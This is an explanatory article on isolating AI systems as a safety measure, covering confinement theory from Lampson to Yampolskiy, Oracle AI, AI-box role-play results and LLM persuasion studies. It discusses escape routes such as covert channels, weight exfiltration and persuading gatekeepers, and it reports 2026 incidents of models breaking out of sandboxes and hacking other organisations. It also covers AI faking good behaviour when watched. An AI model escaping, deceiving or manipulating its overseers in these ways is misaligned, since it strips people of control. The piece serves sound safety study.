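# Isolating AI from the internet as a safety measure: the proposals, and the case that isolation is not enough

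## What isolating an AI means and what its critics claim

Isolating an AI system means running it on computers that let it affect the world only through channels its operators allow. Supporters regard this as a basic precaution, and in October 2026 more than 400 scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called for isolating AI models that are good at hacking. Critics answer that an AI may escape, that people may let it out, or that it can do harm while still isolated.

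The general term for such measures is containment, though older texts also use boxing or confinement. The reference entry on boxing at LessWrong, a web forum on reasoning and AI risk, defines it as isolating a powerful AI so that it cannot interact with the world, "save for limited communication with its human liaison". The entry names two challenges: keeping the AI from acting on the world, and keeping it from persuading someone to let it out.

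### Four degrees of isolation

In public debate, "cut off from the internet" can mean any of four arrangements, which differ a good deal in what they would stop.

The lightest form of isolation is a software rule. The AI runs in an ordinary data centre, on machines with a working network connection, and a program such as a firewall blocks any traffic the operators have not approved. Engineers call this kind of restricted environment a sandbox. Software enforces most of a sandbox's limits, and the sandbox may share machines or networks with other systems. Because a route to the internet still exists, the isolation depends on the software being free of flaws and on the staff having set it up correctly.

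Operators can also supply an offline web copy, a stored or simulated set of web pages that a model browses instead of the live internet. This suits the training of agents, AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps and often have to look things up. The copy removes a legitimate reason for a live connection, so operators need to make fewer exceptions to their rules. However, it does not itself block a connection. If the facility is on a network, operators still rely on software to isolate the model.

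An air gap means that no cable or radio link joins the AI's computers to any outside network, so a firewall mistake cannot put the AI online. Staff still carry programs and data in and results out. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, notes that intruders can "sometimes" breach even supposedly air-gapped systems with ingenuity or a little help. He is writing about outsiders getting in, but the same weaknesses may also help an AI get out.

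The strictest arrangement also limits who may talk to the system and what it may say. Operators might admit only a few named people and accept only answers in a fixed form. They would do this because conversation also links the system to the outside world, even after its network cables are removed. LessWrong's "box" is close to this arrangement.

Coverage of the October letter blurs the differences between these measures. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* (2026) describes the request as "air gapping" in the text and as a cut-off from the internet in the headline. Kervin (2026), in *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures*, reports that the signatories want the models "cut off from the internet by default". Karadeglija (2026), in *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made*, describes a call for "better containment measures".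 An air gap would fit all of these descriptions, but a well-made firewall rule, which is a much weaker measure, would arguably fit Kervin's and Karadeglija's.

### The weak claim and the strong claim

Critics of isolation may be making either of two claims. The weak claim is that isolation alone is not enough, because it leaves open some realistic path to serious harm. The strong claim is that isolation gives little safety, so harm is about as likely with it as without it.

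Let *p* be the probability of serious harm from a system that runs without isolation, and *q* the probability from the same system in isolation. The weak claim is that *q* is still too high to accept. The strong claim is that *q*/*p* is close to 1. Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 10% and *q* is 2%. Anyone who finds a 2% chance of serious harm intolerable should accept the weak claim, but the strong claim is false because isolation has removed four fifths of the risk.

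Evidence that isolation is insufficient therefore need not show that it is nearly worthless. One convincing account of how an isolated system could do serious harm may be enough to support the weaker claim. The stronger claim requires a comparison, which a collection of failures cannot provide because it leaves out the occasions when the barrier held. A critic could also support the stronger claim by arguing that isolation makes owners careless. If they build more dangerous systems or skip other safeguards as a result, isolation could lose much of its benefit. That may be true, but it needs separate evidence about how owners behave.

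LessWrong's entry accepts the weak claim but not the strong one. It says long-term boxing of a general AI is unlikely to succeed, but that attempts "may add some degree of safety". Verma (2026) makes a more recent version of the argument in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, an article for the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit. Verma argues that AI companies moved quickly to lock down their systems after the break-outs of summer 2026, while the ability to detect a loss of control has lagged behind what the systems can do: "we can't contain or control what we can't see." This is a reason to add detection to containment, not to drop containment.

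The degree of isolation also matters here. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) counted three major incidents by September 2026 in which agents evaded containment. All three involved software sandboxes, the lightest degree of isolation. LessWrong's doubts are about the strictest degree, and concern a possible superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, that persuades its keeper to release it. Neither body of argument directly tests an air gap around a model of roughly present-day ability, which lies between the two and is roughly what the October letter asks for.

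### Five ways isolation can fail

The objections to isolation come down to five ways in which harm could still occur:

1. **Technical break-out:** the system finds and exploits a weakness in the barrier and reaches something outside.
2. **Persuasion:** the system convinces or deceives the people in charge, and they let it out.
3. **Permitted outputs:** the system stays inside, but people act on its answers, designs or computer code, and these do the damage.
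4. **The owner's decision:** the owner connects the system to the outside world because it is of too little use in isolation.
5. **Other developers:** somebody else builds a comparable system and does not isolate it.

A better barrier helps with only some of these. An air gap mainly defends against technical break-out. Limits on conversation address persuasion and permitted outputs, but they make the system less useful, which gives the owner more reason to connect it. No barrier can prevent harm that results from the owner's decision to connect the system or from the conduct of other developers, because no barrier is in place when that harm occurs. Only something that binds the developers themselves, such as a law or an agreement, could prevent it.

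### Lampson's confinement problem

Engineers were asking how to seal off an untrustworthy program half a century before the October letter. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, the computer scientist Butler Lampson (1973) described a customer who gives private data to a "service", a program owned by someone else, such as a tax calculator. The service can harm the customer by doing its job badly or by leaking the data to its owner. Bad work shows up as wrong output, but a leak generally leaves no sign. Lampson called the task of constraining a service so that it cannot leak the "confinement problem". He wanted a method that would stop any program from leaking data, even if the program no longer worked when confined.

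Lampson's "total isolation" rule, under which a confined program makes no calls on any other program, is enough to guarantee this if the program also keeps no memory from one use to the next. He called the rule "quite impractical". A program depends on the supervisor, the part of the computer system that manages files, memory and processor time, and even harmless-looking interactions with it can leak information. He therefore relaxed the rule to let a confined program call any program that is also confined or that the customer trusts. Nobody can confine the supervisor, so the customer has to trust it, and the problem becomes building a trustworthy supervisor.

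To isolate an AI, its designers would have to list and block every channel through which information might leave. Lampson sorted these channels into three kinds. Storage channels are places where the confined program can write something that an unconfined program later reads. Legitimate channels are messages that the confined program is supposed to send its owner, such as the bill, into which it could encode a few extra bits. Covert channels are features not meant to carry information, such as the program's effect on the machine's load.

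He thought designers could close the storage channels with fairly straightforward techniques once they had identified them all. For legitimate and covert channels, he proposed that the customer specify what goes into them and that the supervisor enforce this, even if it means slowing the program down. For example, the customer can calculate the correct bill from published terms. Enforcement might take a lot of resources, so he also proposed a less demanding option, which is to tolerate some leakage but limit its rate. Steven Lipner replied in 1975 with *A Comment on the Confinement Problem*. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, he concluded that designers can close the storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the covert ones seems to bring an "unreasonable performance penalty".

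Lampson was generally hopeful and wrote that it might be feasible to put his principles into practice. But he admitted that a rigorous way of identifying every channel is unlikely to exist for a system of even moderate complexity. Critics of isolation can use this admission to support the weak claim, since the builders of a container can never be quite sure that their list of channels is complete. It does little to support the strong claim, because leaking a few bits through an overlooked channel is very different from having an open connection.

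Lampson's problem also differs from the AI case because his customer worried about what reached the program's owner, while the operators of a powerful AI have to worry about what reaches them. Lampson did not try to solve that second problem. He saw no general technical remedy for a service that does its job badly, short of certifying the program, but observed that the customer could at least point to the wrong output and claim restitution. That helps little if the output is a design that nobody can check, or if the damage can't be repaired.

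### Limiting what an AI can do and shaping what it wants

Lampson took the program's intentions as given and asked how to confine it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided methods of controlling an AI into two kinds, capability control and motivation selection. Capability control limits what an AI can do. It includes confinement, or boxing, as well as deliberately keeping a system weak, giving it incentives to behave, and setting tripwires that shut it down at signs of trouble. Motivation selection shapes what the AI wants, so that it would not do harm even if it could. Most of what researchers now call alignment is motivation selection.

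Bostrom treats capability control as a supplement to motivation selection because barriers become less reliable as systems improve. A barrier works only if people can prevent the flaws an AI could find, and a more intelligent AI can find more of them. The barrier is therefore least dependable when the system is most dangerous. A system with the right aims would not try to get past the barrier. Unless the owners intend to keep the system sealed forever, they will also have to rely on its motives eventually.

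The argument is strong against a box offered as a complete and permanent solution, but weaker against one used as a temporary measure. Motivation selection can also fail, and as long as nobody can reliably verify a system's goals, a barrier may limit the damage from a mistake and give people time to notice it. Bostrom's position allows this use, because he holds only the weak claim that isolation is a supplement.

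### Break-out and full escape

When a barrier fails, the developer's ability to stop the AI depends on where it is running afterwards. In a break-out, the system reaches something outside its permitted environment while still running on its developer's computers. In a full escape, a copy of the system runs on computers that the developer does not control. A developer that notices a break-out can stop the system by switching off its own machines, but this would not affect an escaped copy.

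Sourbut's typology of October 2026 distinguishes breaking in, breaking out, full escape, and insider infiltration. He writes that AI systems have already broken in and broken out, while full escape and insider infiltration "remain hypothetical but perhaps nearby". A single episode can involve more than one type. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI models broke out of a sandboxed test environment and then broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* describes Claude models hacking three organisations from "supposedly sealed-off environments". Despite the newsletter's title, neither case was a full escape by Sourbut's account.

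Headlines can use the word "escaped" even more loosely, so it is weak evidence that an AI defeated a barrier. Miner (2026), in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, sorts the year's reports into four groups, which include a misconfigured test and a controlled study with a honeypot, a decoy that researchers set up to see what a system will do.

How good a barrier has to be also depends on whether it must prevent break-out or only full escape. To escape fully, a model has to move a copy of itself, and the file of numbers that makes up a large model is very big. If that file is one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits, and the operators follow Lampson's easier course by limiting all outgoing channels to a combined 100 bits per second, the copy would take 8 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 2,500 years, to leave. A message of 1,000 characters, at 8 bits each, would take 80 seconds. Limiting the rate of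 leakage can therefore make it much harder for a model to send itself out over a wire, but it does almost nothing to stop one persuasive paragraph from getting out.

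## The sealed superintelligence of Chalmers and Yampolskiy

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge was already worried about persuasive messages in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a NASA symposium essay on what would follow the creation of minds greater than ours. Eric Drexler, a writer on nanotechnology, had argued that people could hold superhuman machines under rules or in physical confinement, examine their results and use them safely. Vinge replied that confinement is "intrinsically impractical".

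Vinge asked the reader to imagine being shut in a house with only limited data access to masters outside, who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would "incidentally set you free". At that ratio, a year for the prisoner is about 32 seconds for the masters, and a master who thinks a piece of advice over for one day gives the prisoner some 2,700 years to prepare the next one. Vinge called a mind that is only faster than a human's "weak superhumanity". He thought that a mind better in kind would differ from it profoundly, much as a human mind differs from a dog's mind running at high speed.

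He was almost as doubtful about building rules into the machine's mind. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less capable than unrestricted versions, so human competition would favour the more dangerous models.

The house-arrest analogy is convincing about time, but it also depends on the prisoner knowing, as a fellow human, what motivates the masters, and on the masters accepting advice in open-ended language. A prisoner who knew nothing about the masters, or who could only nod and shake their head, would accomplish much less in those 2,700 years. Thinking faster would not help the prisoner much in learning about the masters, since they react at their own pace. The philosopher David Chalmers later proposed keeping the AI ignorant of its human captors, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed severely restricting what it can say to them.

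### Chalmers's simulated world

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) examined the idea that machines more intelligent than people would design still better machines, and so on up to superintelligence. He used "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He discussed safeguards on a system's values and on its relations with people. He called the second kind external constraints and wanted them mainly for checking, because even designers who have tried to build a benign system will want to verify that it is benign before they give it free access to the world.

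Chalmers's proposal starts with a simulated world inside a computer. The builders choose its laws so that nothing anyone does inside can open a way out. (Chalmers contrasts this with the film *The Matrix*, in which taking a red pill lets people leave the simulation.) They then develop the AI within that world, perhaps through many generations of systems that each create a better one. *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blogger's report of an earlier talk by Chalmers, helps to explain why he did not suggest building an AI first and locking it up afterwards. He thought simulated evolution was the most plausible route to superhuman intelligence ("where my money is"), so the AI would originate in the virtual world.

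No information about our world should get in. The builders do not talk to the systems or give them access to facts about people. They also minimize design quirks, because an intelligent inhabitant might notice that somebody had designed its world and draw conclusions about the designer.

Meanwhile the builders watch from outside, studying the systems' behavior and internal processes in many environments. If they dislike what they see, they can leave the systems in isolation. Chalmers thought that switching off the simulation might be unacceptable, since doing this to conscious systems "would be a form of genocide", but the builders could slow the simulation's clock and work on other systems in other worlds. If they like what they see, they lower the barriers in stages, first allowing limited communication and only later connecting the systems to physical equipment and giving them access to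 their own code.

Today's language models break the rule against input from the start, because they learn from a vast amount of human writing. Chalmers warned that a superintelligence with access to human texts could easily model much of our psychology. An offline copy of the web would also break the rule, even though it opens no connection to the internet. An air gap around a language model, however well made, therefore does not create a leakproof world in Chalmers's sense.

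### Why a perfect seal would be pointless

Chalmers concluded that a truly leakproof singularity is "impossible, or at least pointless". To be useful or even interesting, an AI must have some effect on people. They must at least be able to observe it, and as soon as they do, information passes from the simulated world into ours. If no information could get out, nobody could observe the AI, and the builders would gain nothing from making the simulated world.

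*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) formalizes the point. It defines a contained machine as one that leaks no classified information through its answers or the way it computes them. Imprisoning a machine completely in a virtual world amounts to classifying all information about the real world, so a completely contained machine cannot help with any real-world problem.

This shows only that some information gets out, and most information is harmless. For Chalmers, the danger is that people can let the AI out. Its creators will presumably keep some way to give it greater access to our world, because many of its benefits depend on that access, and what they observe will influence whether they use it. An AI that could talk to them might describe the diseases it would cure and the lives it would save. An AI that could not talk, but understood people, could still act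 in whatever way would lead its observers to release it.

One such way is to behave well, so good behaviour is weaker evidence of good values in a system that can guess it is being watched. Keeping information out helps here too, because a system that doesn't suspect it is being watched has no reason to fake good behaviour.

Chalmers thought that a superintelligence with no input at all might still find hints that its designers had overlooked. Even without hints, it might devise strategies based on the mere possibility that designers of various sorts exist. He therefore concluded that confining a superintelligence to a virtual world is "almost certainly impossible".

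That conclusion is stronger than the reasons he gives for it. Several possibilities do not establish a near certainty, and a plan to win over designers of unknown psychology would involve guesswork. Chalmers's confidence seems to come largely from his definition of AI++. If a mind is as far above us as we are above mice, it is hard to name anything it could not do. But the argument then applies much less to systems nearer our own level.

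### What an imperfect seal still buys

Chalmers himself thought the prospects better in the early stages, with AI and AI+. He argued that builders who avoid red pills and communication can reasonably expect at least an initial period in which to observe the systems without giving them control over our world. He judged the method "almost certainly safer than building AI in physically embodied form". The comparison is with robots, which may compete with people for space and energy and can hurt them directly. He did not compare a simulated world with an ordinary program on a networked computer, the more likely alternative today.

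An AI in a simulation can run only as fast as the host machine allows, and simulating a whole physical world would take an enormous amount of processing. A design that needs less processing gives the world simple physics and runs the minds as separate processes, much as virtual worlds already do. The inhabitants would then presumably find no brains when they examined their bodies, and Chalmers expected them to conclude that mind and body are separate. They would also find it harder to improve themselves. He thought this might not be a bad thing, because observers could study early systems without worrying about runaway growth in intelligence.

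In a footnote, Chalmers condensed his advice into seven maxims. Human-friendly values come near the top, and the last three maxims are "Create AI in virtual worlds", "No red pills" and "Minimize input". Like Bostrom a few years later, he wanted the barrier to supplement good values.

### Yampolskiy's definition of the problem

Yampolskiy (2012), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, treated Chalmers's ideal as a problem in computer security. He defined the AI confinement problem as the challenge of restricting an AI to an environment from which it cannot exchange information with the outside, through legitimate or covert channels, unless the confinement authority has approved the exchange. Even one unapproved bit would count as an escape, which makes this standard much stricter than preventing full escape.

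The channels come from Lampson's confinement problem, and Yampolskiy's later essay *The AI containment problem* restates Lampson's rules as four "Laws of Confinement". Lampson feared a leak to the program's owner, whereas Yampolskiy's program needs no accomplice because it may itself be the adversary. Yampolskiy's definition also covers exchange in both directions, which fits Chalmers's warning about information leaking in. The harm also arises differently, since a message from an AI does damage only if a person or machine outside acts on it, whereas private data is compromised once the wrong person reads it.

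The definition's reference to approval leaves a gap. An AI has not, strictly speaking, escaped if it persuades the people in charge to approve an internet connection, or if it sends a harmful design through an approved channel. Both can cause harm, so a protocol has to deal with persuasion and permitted outputs separately from escape.

A companion paper, *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* (Yampolskiy, 2012), reviewed the earlier schemes of Drexler, Vinge and Chalmers, as well as Bostrom's idea of an AI that only answers questions. It also covered the role-plays in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, playing a boxed AI, talked some of his keepers into releasing him. Yampolskiy reported a general consensus among researchers that nobody could maintain such confinement.

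Yampolskiy was a little more hopeful. He wrote that nobody had mathematically proved long-term confinement impossible, and he compared it to prison. Some inmates have escaped even from maximum-security prisons, but prisons still make society safer overall. He also saw problems with the alternatives. He thought a worldwide ban on AI research was unenforceable, and he expected any explicit set of rules to have loopholes. A fundamentally friendly AI seemed very likely to work "if implemented correctly", but nobody knew how to build one. Research on confinement could at least draw on well-funded fields such as network security and encryption.

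The comparison with prison, however, understates the difficulty of confining a superintelligence. Prison guards are roughly as clever as inmates, and one escape does not undo the good of holding everyone else. With a single superintelligence, one escape might defeat the whole purpose of confinement. The comparison is a fair reply to anyone who thinks an imperfect barrier is worthless, but it cannot show that the barrier is good enough.

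### Safe questions and one-bit answers

Vinge's prisoner gets free by giving advice, so Yampolskiy's protocol lets the AI give almost no advice. Operators may ask only what he called "safe questions", which a human could answer without help from a superintelligence, and they restrict the form of the answer.

His example is a scientist with two potential cures for cancer that seem equally promising. Each would take about three years to develop and test. The scientist asks the AI which to try first. The answer fits into one bit, which makes it hard to hide an additional message in it. If the scientist tries the wrong cure first, humanity still gets the right one, but three years later.

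Suppose that exactly one of the two cures works. A scientist who chooses by coin toss needs three or six years, or 4.5 on average. With a one-bit answer from an honest and correct AI, the wait is three years, and with one from an AI that always lies, it is six. The answer can therefore shorten or lengthen the average wait by a year and a half, and even a hostile AI can't make the wait longer than an unlucky coin toss would. Yampolskiy wrote that the AI's help would only speed up progress and would not change the outcome. The cure does arrive either way, but a lying AI could slow progress down.

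Several other measures surround the questions:

- A group of experts reviews each question to make sure it is safe.
- Unintelligent programs, with no option to release the AI, handle all supervision, maintenance and interaction. This removes the guard whom an AI might persuade or upset. Yampolskiy imagined a religious guard whom the AI confronts with contradictions in his scripture.
- The designers obscure the AI's source code and hardware. They supply important modules in homomorphically encrypted form, meaning that a computer can calculate with them without being able to read them. The AI could use these modules but not study them.

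Yampolskiy believed the protocol to be verifiably secure against leaks even if the AI had its full description.

### What ten answers can carry

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and each further answer doubles the number of possible messages. Ten answers can therefore send out at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different messages. A page of 3,000 characters, at 8 bits each, takes 24,000 bits, enough for a number of different messages that is more than 7,000 digits long. The table shows how many ten-answer sessions it would take to send out various things, using the one-terabyte model from the earlier example of a full escape.

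| What leaves | Bits | Sessions of ten answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 10 | 1 |
| A page of 3,000 characters | 24,000 | 2,400 |
| A one-terabyte model | 8 × 10¹² | 800 billion |

At one session a day, the model would need about two billion years to send out a copy of itself. A page of text would take six and a half years, or perhaps one year if well compressed. The limit therefore practically rules out full escape through the answer channel. It also rules out an eloquent plea or a long piece of harmful code, unless the operators keep asking questions for years and somebody pieces the bits together.

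The operators have a further protection, which may matter more than the count. They wrote both possible answers to every question in advance, so the AI can only choose between them. If all 1,024 combinations of answers would lead to acceptable results, then none of the AI's choices can do much harm through this channel. But the experts would have to check the combinations as well as the questions, because ten individually harmless choices may be harmful together. With thirty questions there are over a billion combinations, too many for any panel to review one by one, so the panel would need some general reason to think that the choices do not interact.

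The count also assumes that nothing else about the answers varies, such as when they arrive. Operators could deal with timing by releasing every answer at a fixed time, but they would still face Lampson's problem that nobody can be sure of having found every channel. Short answers also do not fix flaws in the container. An AI that can exploit a weakness in the surrounding software does not need the answer channel, and the unintelligent programs that replace the human guard may have weaknesses too. Somebody must also maintain the rules, and that person will be able to change them.

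That power is likely to be a temptation, because safe questions are not very useful. By definition, people could answer them without the AI, given time, so the AI saves work but never tells anyone something beyond human reach. Real problems probably also rarely offer a set of equally promising options with no dangerous answer among them. A scientist who has benefited from ten one-bit answers will soon want to ask why one cure is better, which takes a paragraph to answer. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (2026), which extends Lampson's problem from specified programs to learnt agents that act strategically, cites his advice to reduce the capacity of channels that nobody can remove "as far as utility permits". Under that advice, how narrow the channel can be depends on what the owner wants from the system.

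Yampolskiy made only a modest claim for the protocol. He wrote in his abstract that it "might delay" potential harm from the singularity while allowing humanity to benefit from superintelligence. In *The AI containment problem*, he calls long-term, secure confinement unlikely and hopes to give researchers "a little more time" to find a permanent solution. The protocol can make each use of the AI safer, but it cannot guarantee that the container has no flaws or that people will follow the rules indefinitely, so the value of the delay depends on how people use it.

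### Yampolskiy's later pessimism

Yampolskiy kept working on containers, and Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) proposed guidelines for reliable sandboxing software. But he became more pessimistic about control in general. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argued that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled, and that the best people can hope for is safer AI, "not 100% Safe AI". He wrote that capability control, including confinement, is generally agreed to offer "at best temporary safety measures". A journal published a version of the paper in 2022.

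He had also shifted the burden of proof. In 2012 he defended research on confinement partly by arguing that nobody had proved it impossible. By 2020 he complained that nobody had published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that the control problem is solvable. Both observations can be true, and neither is evidence of how well a particular container would work.

In his 2020 argument, Yampolskiy deliberately concentrated on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He accepted that people can fully control a simple program that plays tic-tac-toe, and he left the cases in between for future work. The models in the October 2026 letter are among those in-between cases.

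Yampolskiy also wrote that where humanity's existence is at stake "there is no such thing as partial safety". This is hard to reconcile with his own comparison to prisons, which are useful even though they provide only partial safety. He is right that nobody should call a system safe because a container has lowered the risk, but anyone who is going to run the system anyway has good reason to use the container.

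## An AI that only answers questions, and the person who guards it

Yampolskiy's protocol lets an AI choose only between answers that people wrote in advance, which rules out most questions anyone would want to ask a superintelligence. An Oracle AI, a proposed system that would compose its own answers but take no other action, would have more freedom. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined ways of controlling an Oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but still potentially dangerous.

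### Why answering seems safer than acting

Stuart Armstrong also set out the case in a shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*. He pictured a machine that has no physical manipulators and communicates with people only by text message. An AI with access to a factory could find many physical ways to escape. A well-designed box would close these off, so the AI could escape only by persuading or deceiving people.

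Armstrong also argued that a safe Oracle is easier to specify than a safe AI that acts in the world. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want an acting AI to follow their own values, but they would all want an Oracle to stay in its box and answer accurately. Human values take a very long description, so he thought that leaving them out might make the task many orders of magnitude easier, though he added that readers need not take this estimate too literally.

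The argument probably overstates the agreement. "How should we reduce traffic deaths?" has many accurate answers, and libertarians and communists may well dispute an Oracle's choice of which one to give or which side effects to mention. Armstrong recognised part of the problem when he warned that the content of an Oracle's answers could push human development in a particular direction.

### The precautions and their weaknesses

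Armstrong wanted physical precautions in every case. Builders could put the computer in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, and bury it in a concrete bunker. The gatekeeper, the person who talks to the AI and has the power to release it, could set off explosives around the computer in an emergency. Armstrong preferred crude barriers to clever ones because an AI might hack an advanced lock but, without limbs, could not break down a wall. None of these measures protects against the AI's answers, which people take outside the bunker and act on.

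Operators can therefore also restrict information. Like Yampolskiy, Armstrong considered limiting the Oracle to very short answers, such as "yes", "no" and "undetermined", which would slow persuasion but not rule it out. Operators can reset the Oracle after each run, which prevents some kinds of long-term plan. Armstrong expected less from restricting what the Oracle learns, a restriction central to Chalmers's simulated world, because every question reveals something about the people who ask it, and they cannot know how much a superintelligence would infer.

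Operators could also try to catch a dishonest Oracle by asking only questions that people could solve themselves, given enough time, and checking a random sample of the answers. They would choose the sample after the Oracle had answered, so it could not know which answers they would check. Armstrong thought a thousand thorough checks would give a pretty good estimate of its trustworthiness, however many questions people asked.

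Checking a sample of an Oracle's answers shows how reliable it is on average. If operators check a thousand answers and all are correct, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of its answers are wrong. But an Oracle that lies once in 100,000 answers has a 99% chance of answering all thousand correctly, and one well-timed lie may be enough to cause the harm that isolation is meant to prevent.

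Operators could also put the same question to several Oracles that cannot communicate. A lie would then escape detection only if they all told the same one, which is unlikely if they have different motives and do not know each other's. Copies of a single model would not meet that condition. Armstrong thought honeypots useful early in development but nearly useless against a superintelligence, which would recognise the trap. He judged that such checks were probably too uncertain to rely on.

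He saw the most room for progress in the Oracle's motives, but here too each method has a weakness:

- **Explicit rules.** Programmers who want to order an AI to stay in its box must define the AI, including copies and near-copies, as well as the box and what counts as staying in. Waste heat may leave the box, for instance, but a laser beam may not. A discovery in physics could make the definitions meaningless.
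- **Training by reward.** This spares programmers the definitions, and developers of today's language models use it heavily. However, nobody can be sure what the system has learnt, or whether the lesson will hold in new situations. The training also teaches social engineering, the manipulation of people, because people hand out the rewards.
- **A utility function.** This is a formula that scores outcomes. Checking that an AI follows such a formula is easier than checking the results of training, but writing a safe one is very hard. Anyone who managed it could probably build a safe acting AI too, and would not need an Oracle.

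A partial solution is to make the Oracle indifferent to how its answers affect people. Armstrong later developed such a design. Occasionally, at random, a device hides an answer from everyone, and an automatic process later scores it against the facts. The Oracle earns reward only for these hidden answers, so it has a reason to be accurate but no reason to manipulate a reader. The method suits forecasts that a machine can score, and each forecast predicts what will happen if nobody reads it.

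Armstrong called his survey of these methods "a generally discouraging exercise". He still considered an Oracle "strictly safer" than a general AI, because it has fewer ways to act and its operators have more ways to control it. His reasoning is convincing if the two systems are equally capable and people treat them with equal caution. But people may trust an Oracle more, and Armstrong warned that society could become so dependent on one that nobody would dare to turn it off.

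### The rules of the AI-box game

Armstrong pointed to the AI-box game, a role-play that Yudkowsky devised in 2002, to show that a gatekeeper might give way. Some people were proposing to build an AI and keep it shut in until it convinced them it was friendly, and they could not imagine it convincing them against their will. Yudkowsky (2002) explained on a mailing list that he wanted to show they were wrong.

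One person plays the AI and another plays the gatekeeper, and they chat by text for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper has not released the AI by the end, the AI player pays an agreed sum. For the first two games, the players agreed in advance only on the minimum time and the secrecy. Yudkowsky wrote down the detailed rules afterwards, though he says he had already followed the rules for the AI player.

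Several rules favour the gatekeeper. The AI player may not offer or threaten anything outside the story, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing that the AI is released does not count. The gatekeeper can refuse for a bad reason or no reason, can drop out of character, and has the final say in disputes about the rules.

Other rules favour the AI. The gatekeeper must stay engaged in the conversation, may not consult anyone, and has sole authority to release the AI. The AI player decides how any test within the story turns out. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, for example, the AI player can simply announce one.

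A win for the AI therefore means that somebody knowingly decided to release it. A win for the gatekeeper does not show that a real AI would have stayed contained, because the gatekeeper can accept a blueprint for a machine that a real AI could use to free itself and still win. The game tests only persuasion, so it does not measure the harm that an Oracle's permitted answers could do.

Neither player may reveal the conversation unless both agree. On the mailing list, Yudkowsky said that readers of a transcript would only say that they "wouldn't have been convinced by that". Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to assume that they would have resisted, but it also prevents them from checking why the gatekeeper gave in.

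### The recorded results

Yudkowsky won his first two games, against Nathan Russell in March 2002 for $10 and David McFadzean in July for $20. People then offered him stakes of thousands of dollars. He played three more games, won the first, lost the next two and stopped. The gatekeeper who released him in the third game later wrote that he had set out to ignore the money, and that he still supported boxing where it makes sense.

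Justin Corwin played the AI far more often than Yudkowsky did. According to LessWrong, he ran 26 games with no time limit and won many but not all of them. The entry doesn't give the exact number of wins. Corwin approached his gatekeepers himself, whereas Yudkowsky's had come to him.

A player known as Tuxedage reported one win as gatekeeper and one as the AI in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. He then played the AI against the two highest bidders and lost both games (*AI Box Experiment Update #3*). He gives his overall record as three wins and three losses, which appears to combine the two roles.

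| Player in the AI's role | Games | Releases | Conditions |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 5 | 3 | Gatekeepers approached him; at least two hours |
| Corwin | 26 | "Many", but not all | He approached the gatekeepers; no time limit |
| Tuxedage, in these two posts | 3 | 1 | Gatekeepers paid to play in the two games he lost |

The two paying gatekeepers had estimated Tuxedage's chance of beating them at 2% and less than 1%, while he had estimated it at 90% and 85%. Both gatekeepers won, but they said they had come close to giving in. Afterwards they estimated that he would beat an average person 80% and 90% of the time.

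Each of them also had some help. One had gotten the rules changed so that the gatekeeper, instead of the AI, decided what was true in the story. The other had read Tuxedage's accounts of his earlier games, and thought there was a large chance that he would have let Tuxedage out if he hadn't. This suggests that preparation may protect a gatekeeper.

At least one other gatekeeper has since reported a defeat, in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*.

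### What the games can show

The games show that people who have firmly decided to refuse can still be persuaded. Some changed their minds within hours, even though only a human was playing the AI. So if someone can't think of an argument that would persuade them, that is poor evidence that none exists.

These games are weak evidence of how often real gatekeepers would give in. Even if Yudkowsky's five opponents had been a random sample, three releases would fit a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, and the opponents were people interested enough in the subject to seek out a game. Corwin's 26 games would be more informative if he had published the number of wins and how he chose his subjects. Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

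The stakes also differed from those of a real project. Someone who releases an imaginary AI loses a small bet, and may find the story interesting enough to go along with it. Yudkowsky's two losses came in games played for much more money. This fits the idea that people resist harder when they have more to lose, although two games are too few to establish it. Real stakes could also help the AI, because a real Oracle might have a real cure to offer.

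A superintelligence could probably do more than a human playing its role. It is harder to say whether a model of roughly present-day ability could. The model may know more than Yudkowsky and never gets tired, but it may be worse at judging a particular person. Experiments with language models measure what they can do more directly.

### Experiments with language models

In 2025, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues paid people to answer quiz questions correctly while chatting with a partner who tried to steer them towards a right or a wrong answer. The partner was either a person who earned a bonus for succeeding or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. Clark covered the study, *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, in his newsletter. Among its 1,242 participants, quiz takers chose the answer the model promoted about 68% of the time, compared with 60%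 for the human persuaders. When the promoted answer was wrong, they chose it about 46% of the time with the model and about 35% with a person.

Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate social and political questions online with either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. Some opponents received basic personal details about the participant, such as age and political affiliation. With those details, GPT-4 was more persuasive than the human opponents in 64% of the comparisons that were not ties. Without them, it had no statistically clear advantage.

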